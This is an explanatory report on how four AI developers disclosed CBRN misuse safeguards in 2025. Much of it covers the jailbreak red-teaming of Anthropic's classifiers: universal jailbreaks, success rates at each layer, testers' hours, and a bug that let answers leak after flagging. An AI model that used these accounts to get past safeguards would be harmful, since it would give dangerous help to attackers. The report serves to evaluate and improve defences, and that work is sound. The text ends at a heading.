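# How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed misuse safeguards in 2025

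## What is a misuse safeguard, and what had developers promised to publish about theirs?

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops a person from getting dangerous help from an AI model. This report covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their developers worry most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Measures against a model that misbehaves on its own are a separate subject. In 2025 four developers released models that they thought might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or for which they could not rule this out: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Each published something about its safeguards, ranging from a few sentences to a long redacted report.

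### Knowledge and novices

Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it scientific, and will explain it to anyone at whatever level they need. This is usually what makes them useful, but xAI (2025) wrote in the safety framework it issued on the last day of that year that, without safeguards, an advanced model could lower the barrier for people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and help them past bottlenecks by compiling knowledge quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes testing the company's models on five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A model can potentially help someone work out why a protocol failed, which goes beyond finding the protocol with a search engine.

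Biology gets most of the attention. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could be worse. It keeps nuclear weapons outside its main thresholds, partly because the crucial know-how is classified and fissile material is hard to get.

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with a stated baseline such as internet search. It depends heavily on who the person is, since a model that repeats textbook virology does little for a virologist but might do a lot for a novice. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the level of "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) explained as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. Novices matter so much because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) rests on the argument that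 a model of this kind could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

If a user asks a well-protected chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the request first goes through an input filter. This filter is a classifier, a separate model that scans the text and blocks it if it looks like weapons work. When Anthropic announced its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called its version Constitutional Classifiers and said it had trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless prompts and answers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. xAI (2025) listed input and output filters among its measures in a draft framework in February 2025.

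A request that gets through reaches the model itself, which should decline it because of its refusal training. Anthropic's earlier models already had this layer. It can be defeated by a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, perhaps by hiding the question in a story or a code. A jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past the protections on most questions in a dangerous field, because an attacker could use it for a whole project.

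If the model does answer, an output classifier scans the answer. This second check is needed because a disguised question can get past the input filter and still produce a recognisably harmful answer.

Some misuse shows up only across a series of questions that each look innocent, so developers also review logs using automated tools and human investigators. OpenAI lists aggregate usage patterns among the things to monitor. Anthropic uses offline classifiers and a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report a working jailbreak) to find jailbreaks that its live filters missed. It then generates synthetic jailbreaks that resemble these and trains a new classifier on them.

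The next step is to ban the account and, in serious cases, refer the user to law enforcement. A ban does little if the same person can open another account, so OpenAI pairs bans with identity checks. One measure it suggests is how many accounts a test attacker can open without detection.

Filters sometimes block legitimate work, and biologists are the most likely to notice. Trusted-access arrangements address this by giving vetted users a model with fewer restrictions, and the developer relies on knowing who those users are. Anthropic's policy requires these arrangements to have alternative controls, such as vetting, secure access and log retention, that give equivalent assurance.

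Stacking layers like this is called defence in depth. If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one in a thousand would get through all three. But a trick that fools the input filter may well fool the output filter too, particularly if the developer trained both on similar examples. The share getting through would then be much closer to one in ten, and testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this.

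All these layers also run on the developer's servers. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any filter and train the refusals away. This is why all the larger frameworks pair deployment measures against misuse with security measures against theft. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its red-teaming tests, in which skilled people try to make the protections fail, may be impossible to pass for a model whose weights are public.

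### From a capability threshold to a set of safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. It centers on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become compulsory. At Anthropic, staff test a new model with its safety training removed, since refusals would hide what it can do. They must then make the case that the model is safely below the threshold. If they succeed, the ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), stay in place. If they fail, the company must treat the model as having crossed the threshold, apply the stronger ASL-3 protections, and check that the model does not need even stronger ones. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and share it with the board and an outside trust.

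Because the burden of proof is on the claim that a model is safe, a developer may switch on stronger protections when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, without finding that it has. This is best called precautionary activation. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, and said that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing cleared the model. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the company's threshold for meaningful help to a novice, while stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of such help. Precaution is sensible when the tests are this uncertain, but it leaves outsiders without a finding on how dangerous the model is.

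Google DeepMind (2025) set an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The alert is meant to go off before a model could reach the CCL between rounds of testing. It triggers an analysis and a response plan, but does not necessarily lead to new safeguards.

The four companies' thresholds differ, and xAI's differs most from the others. Google reworded its threshold in September, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August that covers malicious use and loss of control. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the framework's misuse test, which requires xAI's model, Grok, to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

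| Framework | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (CBRN-3) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons, with significant help | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats, with meaningful help | Tools available in 2021 |
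| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (CBRN uplift 1) | A low-resourced actor | Use dual-use scientific protocols, with a substantial rise in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not in the definition |
| Google, September 2025 (CBRN uplift level 1) | Low to medium resourced actors | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not a capability test | Limit on Grok's behaviour: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None |

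The developers chose old baselines deliberately. If each model were compared only with last year's tools, including last year's models, the field could pass the danger point through a series of small steps without any single release crossing a threshold. Anthropic, unlike the others, specifies that its hypothetical attacker has funding, up to a year and no specialist training. It also admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

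The qualifying words are a bigger problem. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. That seems right, and Anthropic's "significantly" is vague in the same way. Google's rewording arguably made matters worse for outsiders, who can at least picture a "mass casualty event", whereas the reference scenarios are Google's own.

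Developers repeatedly cite two tests as evidence about these thresholds. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions, and its biology section serves as a proxy for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. A high score shows that a model has the kind of knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but not that it can guide a beginner through the work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical laboratory virology, with images as well as text. In its February draft, xAI gave VCT reference scores of 22.1% for expert virologists answering in their own specialities and 35.4% for the best models of January 2025.

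### Four kinds of document

The framework is the standing policy and applies to every model until the company revises it. Google and xAI each revised theirs twice in 2025.

A system card or model card comes with a particular model. Anthropic's policy describes model cards as covering capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use the term "system card", and Google and xAI mostly use "model card", but the name is a poor guide to the contents. The cards cover a broad range of topics. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card discusses invented facts, social bias and malicious web pages before biology.

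In a safeguards report, a developer argues that its protections are good enough. OpenAI wants its reports to cover the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the risk that remains, and any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI says it adopted the idea in parallel with Anthropic. Both companies write these reports for their own decision-makers, so the public normally gets a summary, a redacted version, or a section of a card.

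### What the companies had promised

The first public promise dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which Musk had announced that same month, was not among them. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the companies pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to include the safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and "the results of adversarial testing" of the model's fitness for deployment.

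The quoted promise is about tests and does not oblige a company to describe its safeguards, though it would be hard to report adversarial testing honestly without saying something about what the testers were attacking. It also covers only models that advance the state of the art, so a company could argue that a given release does not.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The UK government announced sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (with Google DeepMind) and xAI. They were to show compliance by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the text reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set thresholds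 at which a risk becomes intolerable, and each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

The signatories agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...", a balance each company judges for itself. Each company was still to share with its home government whatever it withheld from the public. It also had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics took part in assessing the risks, so a company that involved no outsiders would have to say so.

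More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts four later signatories and, by December 2025, twelve companies with published frameworks. A published framework can still lack detail. xAI's draft, dated 10 February in time for the French summit, printed "X%" instead of thresholds for the WMDP and VCT benchmarks, with examples in brackets.

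Three of the developers also made promises in their own frameworks, and these differ a good deal:

- Anthropic will publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, leaving out sensitive details.
- OpenAI will include information about its safeguards for any model beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.
- Google "aims" to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It makes no promise to the public, and on a plain reading none to governments either once it considers the risk mitigated.

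So Google's public commitments came almost entirely from the White House and Seoul texts and a similar G7 code of October 2023. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn called this an apparent violation of its pledges. They also noted that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Neither case carried a penalty, because legal duties to publish came later.

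### Six questions to ask of a disclosure

Promises this loose are a poor yardstick. It is more useful to put the same questions to every disclosure, whatever its title or length.

1. Which threat? The developer should say whom it is trying to stop, and from doing what. Anthropic aims its ASL-3 deployment measures at long, end-to-end CBRN work, and openly excludes single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.
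2. Which measures? A list of layers is a start. It matters as well whether they cover every route to the model, including other companies' cloud platforms.
3. How well did they do in tests? Useful figures include the share of dangerous requests a classifier catches, the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, and the effort red-teamers needed to get through. OpenAI also suggests the time taken to patch a new jailbreak.
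4. Why is that enough? A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests may be ample or hopeless, depending on how often an attacker can retry. The full answer is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. "Enough" can also be relative to competitors: Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to lower their requirements, under conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, and Google may count rivals' models when it judges its own.
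5. Who checked? Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but of whether it followed its procedures, leaving aside whether the outcome was safe. OpenAI promises outside testing of safeguards where it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.
6. What is missing? A black bar at least marks the place where something was. An omission with no mark is harder to spot, and usually comes to light only by comparison with what another developer published.

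Good answers show that a developer has reported well, and it is possible to report a weak test very clearly.

Most of the evidence comes from eight releases in 2025:

- 25 March: Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind)
- 22 May: Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), the company's first model under ASL-3
- 9 July: Grok 4 (xAI)
- 17 July: ChatGPT agent (OpenAI)
- 1 August: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind)
- 7 August: GPT-5 (OpenAI)
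- 17 November: Grok 4.1 (xAI)
- 18 November: Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind)

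## What protections did Anthropic describe for Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with two documents about its safeguards, each 25 pages long. They overlap a good deal, but Anthropic wrote them for different readers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), hereafter the "activation report", gives the general account of the protections. It covers both the deployment and security parts of the ASL-3 Standard and reprints the requirements in full, so readers can compare what Anthropic did with what it had promised. Anthropic addressed the report to other developers, policymakers and the public, and disclaims any "total assurance" in the conclusion.

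Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted copy of the internal safeguards report required by the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It argues that the deployment measures meet the ASL-3 standard. The activation report covers security.

### Why Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4

The decision goes back to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic judged that model far enough below its CBRN threshold for the ordinary ASL-2 protections, but it had seen some improvement on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. It therefore decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections running before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice with them.

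In one trial, participants worked on planning and acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others also with a Claude model whose safeguards had been removed. Anthropic (2025) reported in a summary on its Transparency Hub that the internet-only group scored 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (the smaller model released alongside Opus 4) 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Each score has a margin of 11 to 13 points, so the ranges for the two models overlap slightly, and this trial alone could hardly justify treating the models differently.

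Anthropic also relied on evidence that Opus 4 did better on virus acquisition tasks, raised more concern in sessions with expert red-teamers, and used tools better. Some outside testers told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested. Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 but, according to Anthropic, did not come near the threshold, and the company released it under ASL-2.

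Anthropic applied these protections without having found that Opus 4 was dangerous. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME report, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". In its announcement, Anthropic presented the choice as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allows. But the policy goes further and requires Anthropic to show that a model is safe. Anthropic had not shown this for Opus 4 by launch day, so on a plain reading the policy did not allow it to release the model under ASL-2.

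### The promise to define the next level first

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) objected in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had dropped an older promise. Anthropic had promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Such a promise commits a company to deciding what would be too dangerous for its new protections before it starts relying on them. By May 2025 Anthropic had published capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the "warning sign evaluations" that it had also promised. The policy contained only a plan to add more information later about the ASL-4 protections.

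A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the safety levels worked. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could rewrite its commitments at any time, saying that changes need the board's approval, in consultation with an outside trust.

The record is mixed on whether Anthropic dropped the commitment "quietly", though the rest of the complaint is better supported. In the changelog at the back of the policy, under March 2025, Anthropic says it decided not to keep the commitment because capability thresholds do not naturally come grouped in levels and the old approach would add needless complexity. On the web page where it logs the same update, Anthropic mentions only the replacement, a general commitment to re-examine its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

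Whether Anthropic fixed its tests in advance probably made little difference for Opus 4. Anthropic's next CBRN threshold is substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which is far beyond helping a novice, so its claim to have ruled out ASL-4 is easy to believe. Tests fixed in advance matter more when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out another threshold, for automating its own research, was "becoming increasingly difficult". That same month it rewrote the whole policy and described the aims in its new safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". The table of contents in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the safety levels their own heading only in an appendix of notes.

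### Whom the protections are meant to stop

Anthropic consulted the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and experts at a meeting arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to work out what a novice attacker would need from a model. It concluded from these discussions that the weapons it worries about take a great deal of knowledge and skill to make, that attempts often fail, and that people frequently get stuck at one or more steps. It does not name the weapons, to avoid encouraging attempts.

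In its safeguards report, Anthropic concludes that a novice would need substantial and persistent guidance, meaning dozens of queries over weeks if not months. Almost everything else in the design follows from this. A trick that works once or a single fact already in textbooks would be of little help. The novice would need a universal jailbreak that still produces detailed, correct answers, because a model that answers in disguised form may omit or garble the details a beginner most needs. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and treats both how widely it works and how good the answers are as matters of degree.

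Anthropic also gives a practical reason for this focus. When it wrote the standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. Its main commitment was to block these jailbreaks.

The weak point is the assumption that a novice would need the model's help over a long period. A novice might instead get a good plan from the model in an afternoon and spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic raises this possibility, says it has no confident view of how likely it is, and has "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis. It argues that anyone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from advice along the way. That is plausible, since laboratory work tends to go wrong in unexpected ways, but it is a judgement about how people would behave, not something the company measured. If that judgement is wrong, a one-day jailbreak could give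 a novice enough help. Anthropic believes its protections would still reduce the risk in such cases, though it is less confident of this.

Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse of that sort. It wanted to focus on the most dangerous misuse, partly so that legitimate users would not find Claude less helpful than its rivals.

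### The measures

Anthropic's main addition to refusal training was a set of language models that classify inputs and outputs in real time. To train them, Anthropic first listed the uses it prohibits, those that could be permissible but bear on its threat models, and those that are clearly fine. It calls this list a constitution, hence the name Constitutional Classifiers, and used it to generate synthetic training examples for each category.

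The middle category is presumably there because weapons work shares so much vocabulary with ordinary biology. A filter trained only on clearly malicious requests and simple homework questions would have little basis for judging a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus. Synthetic data should also make the system easier to adjust, since the company can revise the list, generate new examples and train again. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic had described an output classifier that updates its score as the model writes, so it can assess an answer before it is complete.

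At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's activation report, which adds that Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Opus 4 still had its refusal training and the other ASL-2 protections, but not the classifiers, which Anthropic called central to its ASL-3 deployment. There is a case for starting with biology, where the worst outcomes are largest. But Anthropic's announcement gives the impression of wider coverage, because it describes classifiers trained on CBRN-related examples that block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information".

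Offline monitoring happens after the conversation. Real-time classifiers run while the user waits, so they have to be fast and use little compute. Offline classifiers can be slower and more powerful. Anthropic uses them to look for jailbreaks, estimate how often its live filters fail, and count legitimate requests that the filters blocked by mistake. They cannot stop an answer that has already gone out, and they can analyze only the data that the company's retention and privacy rules let it keep. The 2024 plans suggest one way this might work, in which a small model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.

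The bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that produce better answers and work on a wider range of questions. Anthropic calculates that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality one would earn $520 an hour. Before the launch, the company ran the bounty with the bug bounty firm HackerOne, using the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, and then moved it to Opus 4. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak so far, which Anthropic patched after paying the finder $25,000.

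The size of the bounty matters because others may also pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic hires threat intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for leaked access keys belonging to customers who are exempt from the filters. If these firms find that universal jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty, Anthropic may raise it. The bounty also lets Anthropic test whether its offline monitors detect people it has paid to get through the filters.

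Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on how widely known it is, how well it works, how many resources a fix would take and how much the fix would bother ordinary users. Anthropic says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may call for a new kind of defence, which could take weeks to months. This measure depends more than any other on how long an attacker is assumed to need Claude's help, because a ten-day gap looks tolerable if the attacker needs months but much worse if an afternoon is enough.

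Anthropic exempts some existing customers from certain classifier actions after staff check that they are genuine organisations, have basic security in place and have followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor these customers and reserves the right to switch the filters back on.

### The seven criteria

Anthropic's policy requires it to show that its protections are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and breaks this down into seven criteria. In the activation report, Anthropic matches each of them with measures:

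| Criterion | What Anthropic must do | Measures it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the threats well enough, and keep revising the map | Consultations with experts |
| Defence in depth | Build layers, each able to catch what the others let through | Real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Red-teaming | Demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get greatly useful information consistently | Red-teaming during development and before release, bug bounty |
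| Rapid remediation | Find and fix breaches before they meaningfully help an attacker | Rapid response techniques |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is acceptable, and review it regularly | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Set rules for relaxing the safeguards, with other controls that give equal assurance | Vetted exemptions |
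| Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere, with some technical differences in monitoring and response |

These criteria date from the October 2024 revision, when Anthropic replaced a list of specific safeguards with outcomes to achieve, so that it could adapt as it learned. This leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The red-teaming criterion, for instance, does not specify a number of hours, a level of access or a pass mark, and Anthropic itself decides whether its case is "compelling". If it decides that it has failed, it must restrict the model's release and stop scaling up.

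Anthropic lists the bug bounty under four of the seven criteria, a heavy reliance on a scheme that works only if the people who find jailbreaks choose to report them. Anthropic says threat intelligence and its own monitoring would catch some of the unreported ones.

In an appendix to the safeguards report, Anthropic says that it keeps the details of its threat models internal, and that it has documented the arrangements for partners' platforms but not shared them. The second omission has some practical importance because Amazon and Google both offered Opus 4 to their own cloud customers.

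The monitoring criterion calls for evidence specified in advance. In its public answer, Anthropic lists several developments to watch, such as the public availability of jailbreaks, the value of a jailbreak compared with the bounty, and signs that the threat model has changed, but gives no figure in that list at which it would have to act. Its promise about procedure is firmer. If it learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer will investigate and take appropriate action within 30 days. Anthropic separately offered test results to argue that the measures were strong enough.

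### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without these safeguards, so the ASL-3 Standard also requires strong protection against most attempts to steal them. Anthropic describes more than 100 new security controls and singles out one as unusual, a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, the cap slows down any attempt to copy them. As an illustration, if they filled a terabyte and the network let out one gigabyte an hour, copying them would take about six weeks. Anthropic calls its caps preliminary and expects to tighten them. An employee who wants access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The standard is meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams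 and ordinary insiders. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", the employees who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it.

This last exclusion was new. Anthropic widened it on 14 May, eight days before the launch, having previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It called the change a minor revision and said the dangers at this level do not warrant protection against such people. Lovely, replying to a reader, considered it a more significant retreat than the one over ASL-4. The worry is that outside criminals commonly get in by hijacking an insider's access, so a company that does not defend against its own privileged staff may also be exposed to gangs it promises to stop. The two-person rule partly addresses this,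 because one hijacked account should not be enough.

Later in 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Claude's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the ASL-3 protections apply in every environment, including cloud platforms. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the scenario was out of scope under the change of 14 May, and that at this level the company was mainly concerned with individuals and small groups of terrorists.

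Habryka himself thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He and Karnofsky disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Habryka read "insider" as someone who works for Anthropic, while Karnofsky read it as anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies. Karnofsky conceded that, even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights" when he had taken it to mean access to the weights themselves. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

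## What evidence did Anthropic give that its protections were enough?

Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from inviting people to break earlier versions of its classifiers. The company also ran automated tests of the version it was about to release and a small trial with novices. It argued that this evidence together showed it met the ASL-3 standard. The tests went fairly well, but the argument is more open to doubt because it rests on an assumption about attackers that none of the tests examined.

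### The research prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the research behind the classifiers, came out in January 2025, four months before Opus 4. It describes a competition in which red-teamers tried to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten dangerous questions on CBRN topics. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer. A language model graded each answer against those of a helpful-only model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well.

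Nobody got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. At a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. The researchers estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000" hours.

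Anthropic also replayed a sample of the attacks against weaker versions of the system. The attacks worked about 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier added too. The 16% figure is low, probably because many testers had changed what the questions asked. Refusal training did very little against people who were trying to get around it, while the output classifier caught about three-quarters of what the input classifier missed.

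But the prototype was too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The team then trained cheaper classifiers on a new set of rules about chemical weapons. These raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. Human red-teamers had spent thousands of hours on the prototype but none on this version, which had passed only automated tests.

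One report in the competition seemed to succeed completely, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Anthropic later had a much larger version of this problem.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's competition asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's answer is that a novice needs help with nearly every step. In a model that Sharma and colleagues call illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and gets partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed help with all of ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. I think any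 such model makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a method that gets through on one step is more likely to get through on the next.

### Eight questions, open to anyone

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons and an automatic grader that gave participants feedback on their answers. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

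Four of the 339 testers succeeded, about 1.2%, but that is not a determined person's chance of success, because Anthropic does not say how long the other 335 kept trying. The testers also got feedback from the grader, which no real attacker would have. They needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question, and the eighth took at least three hours even after they had answered the other seven. Without that feedback, a novice who cannot tell a correct protocol from a garbled one would not know what to fix.

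However, 50 hours is little more than a working week, and the attacker in Anthropic's threat model has weeks or months. The time needed would not by itself stop someone as skilled as these four. The protection therefore depends on novices lacking that skill, and on Anthropic finding out when somebody publishes or sells a working method.

It is also unclear how many of the four found a universal jailbreak. The first person cleared all eight levels on 9 February, after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in a post reproduced by The Decoder (2025) that a universal jailbreak had yet to be found, so clearing every level did not by itself count as finding one. Anthropic lists the four under a heading about universal jailbreaks in its safeguards report, but does not say how many used one method for all eight levels.

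Anthropic argues that these jailbreaks made the answers worse. Across the eight questions, the passing answers scored about 69% of the helpful-only model's total. The company describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only ones 4.4. It also concedes that much of the gap probably arose because testers moved on as soon as they passed. The testers' scores support this explanation, since they total 38.7 points against pass marks totalling 35.

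The most important caveat is that Anthropic did not deploy these classifiers. The deployed ones are smaller and tuned to block less harmless traffic, so Anthropic warns that they may be less robust. It adds that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others, and that attackers had little experience with classifiers at the time and will learn. The challenge was also about chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers guarding Opus 4 at launch covered only biological ones.

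### Tests of the classifiers it meant to release

For the release candidates, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests. Its classifiers blocked 64.6% of items in WMDP and 72.3% in VCT, the two biology benchmarks that developers cite most, counting a block on either the question or the model's answer. Anthropic had not expected 100%, because both benchmarks deliberately leave out the most hazardous material. The classifiers should therefore not block many of the items, and a filter that blocked all of them would probably be useless to a virologist. The classifiers blocked all the material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack, which is much closer to the threat.

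Anthropic then tested the classifiers against known jailbreaks. It applied these to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. A second set contained only attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, against 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood the thousands of hours of red-teaming, which reduced the share getting through by about three-quarters.

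This is decent evidence that the new classifiers did not become less effective when they were made smaller. But both tests used existing attacks, and people who study a new defence will look for new ones. The bug bounty and other red-teaming of the new system are more direct tests of its resistance to new attacks. They found several methods that extracted relevant information, in most cases badly degraded, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. It did not publish the number of testers or hours for this work, so outsiders cannot compare it with the public challenge.

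Anthropic also tested how fast it could respond to new attacks. It split about 16,000 prompts from the original competition by date, retrained a classifier on synthetic variations of the earlier attacks, and tested it on the later ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

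The split imitates real life reasonably well, but the same pool of testers wrote both halves, and many of them presumably reused approaches they had already tried. In its activation report, Anthropic says that retraining helps less against attacks unlike those in the training data. Retraining also made the classifier wrongly block more of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The share rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more training examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reduce this.

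### Twenty-four novices and one jailbreak

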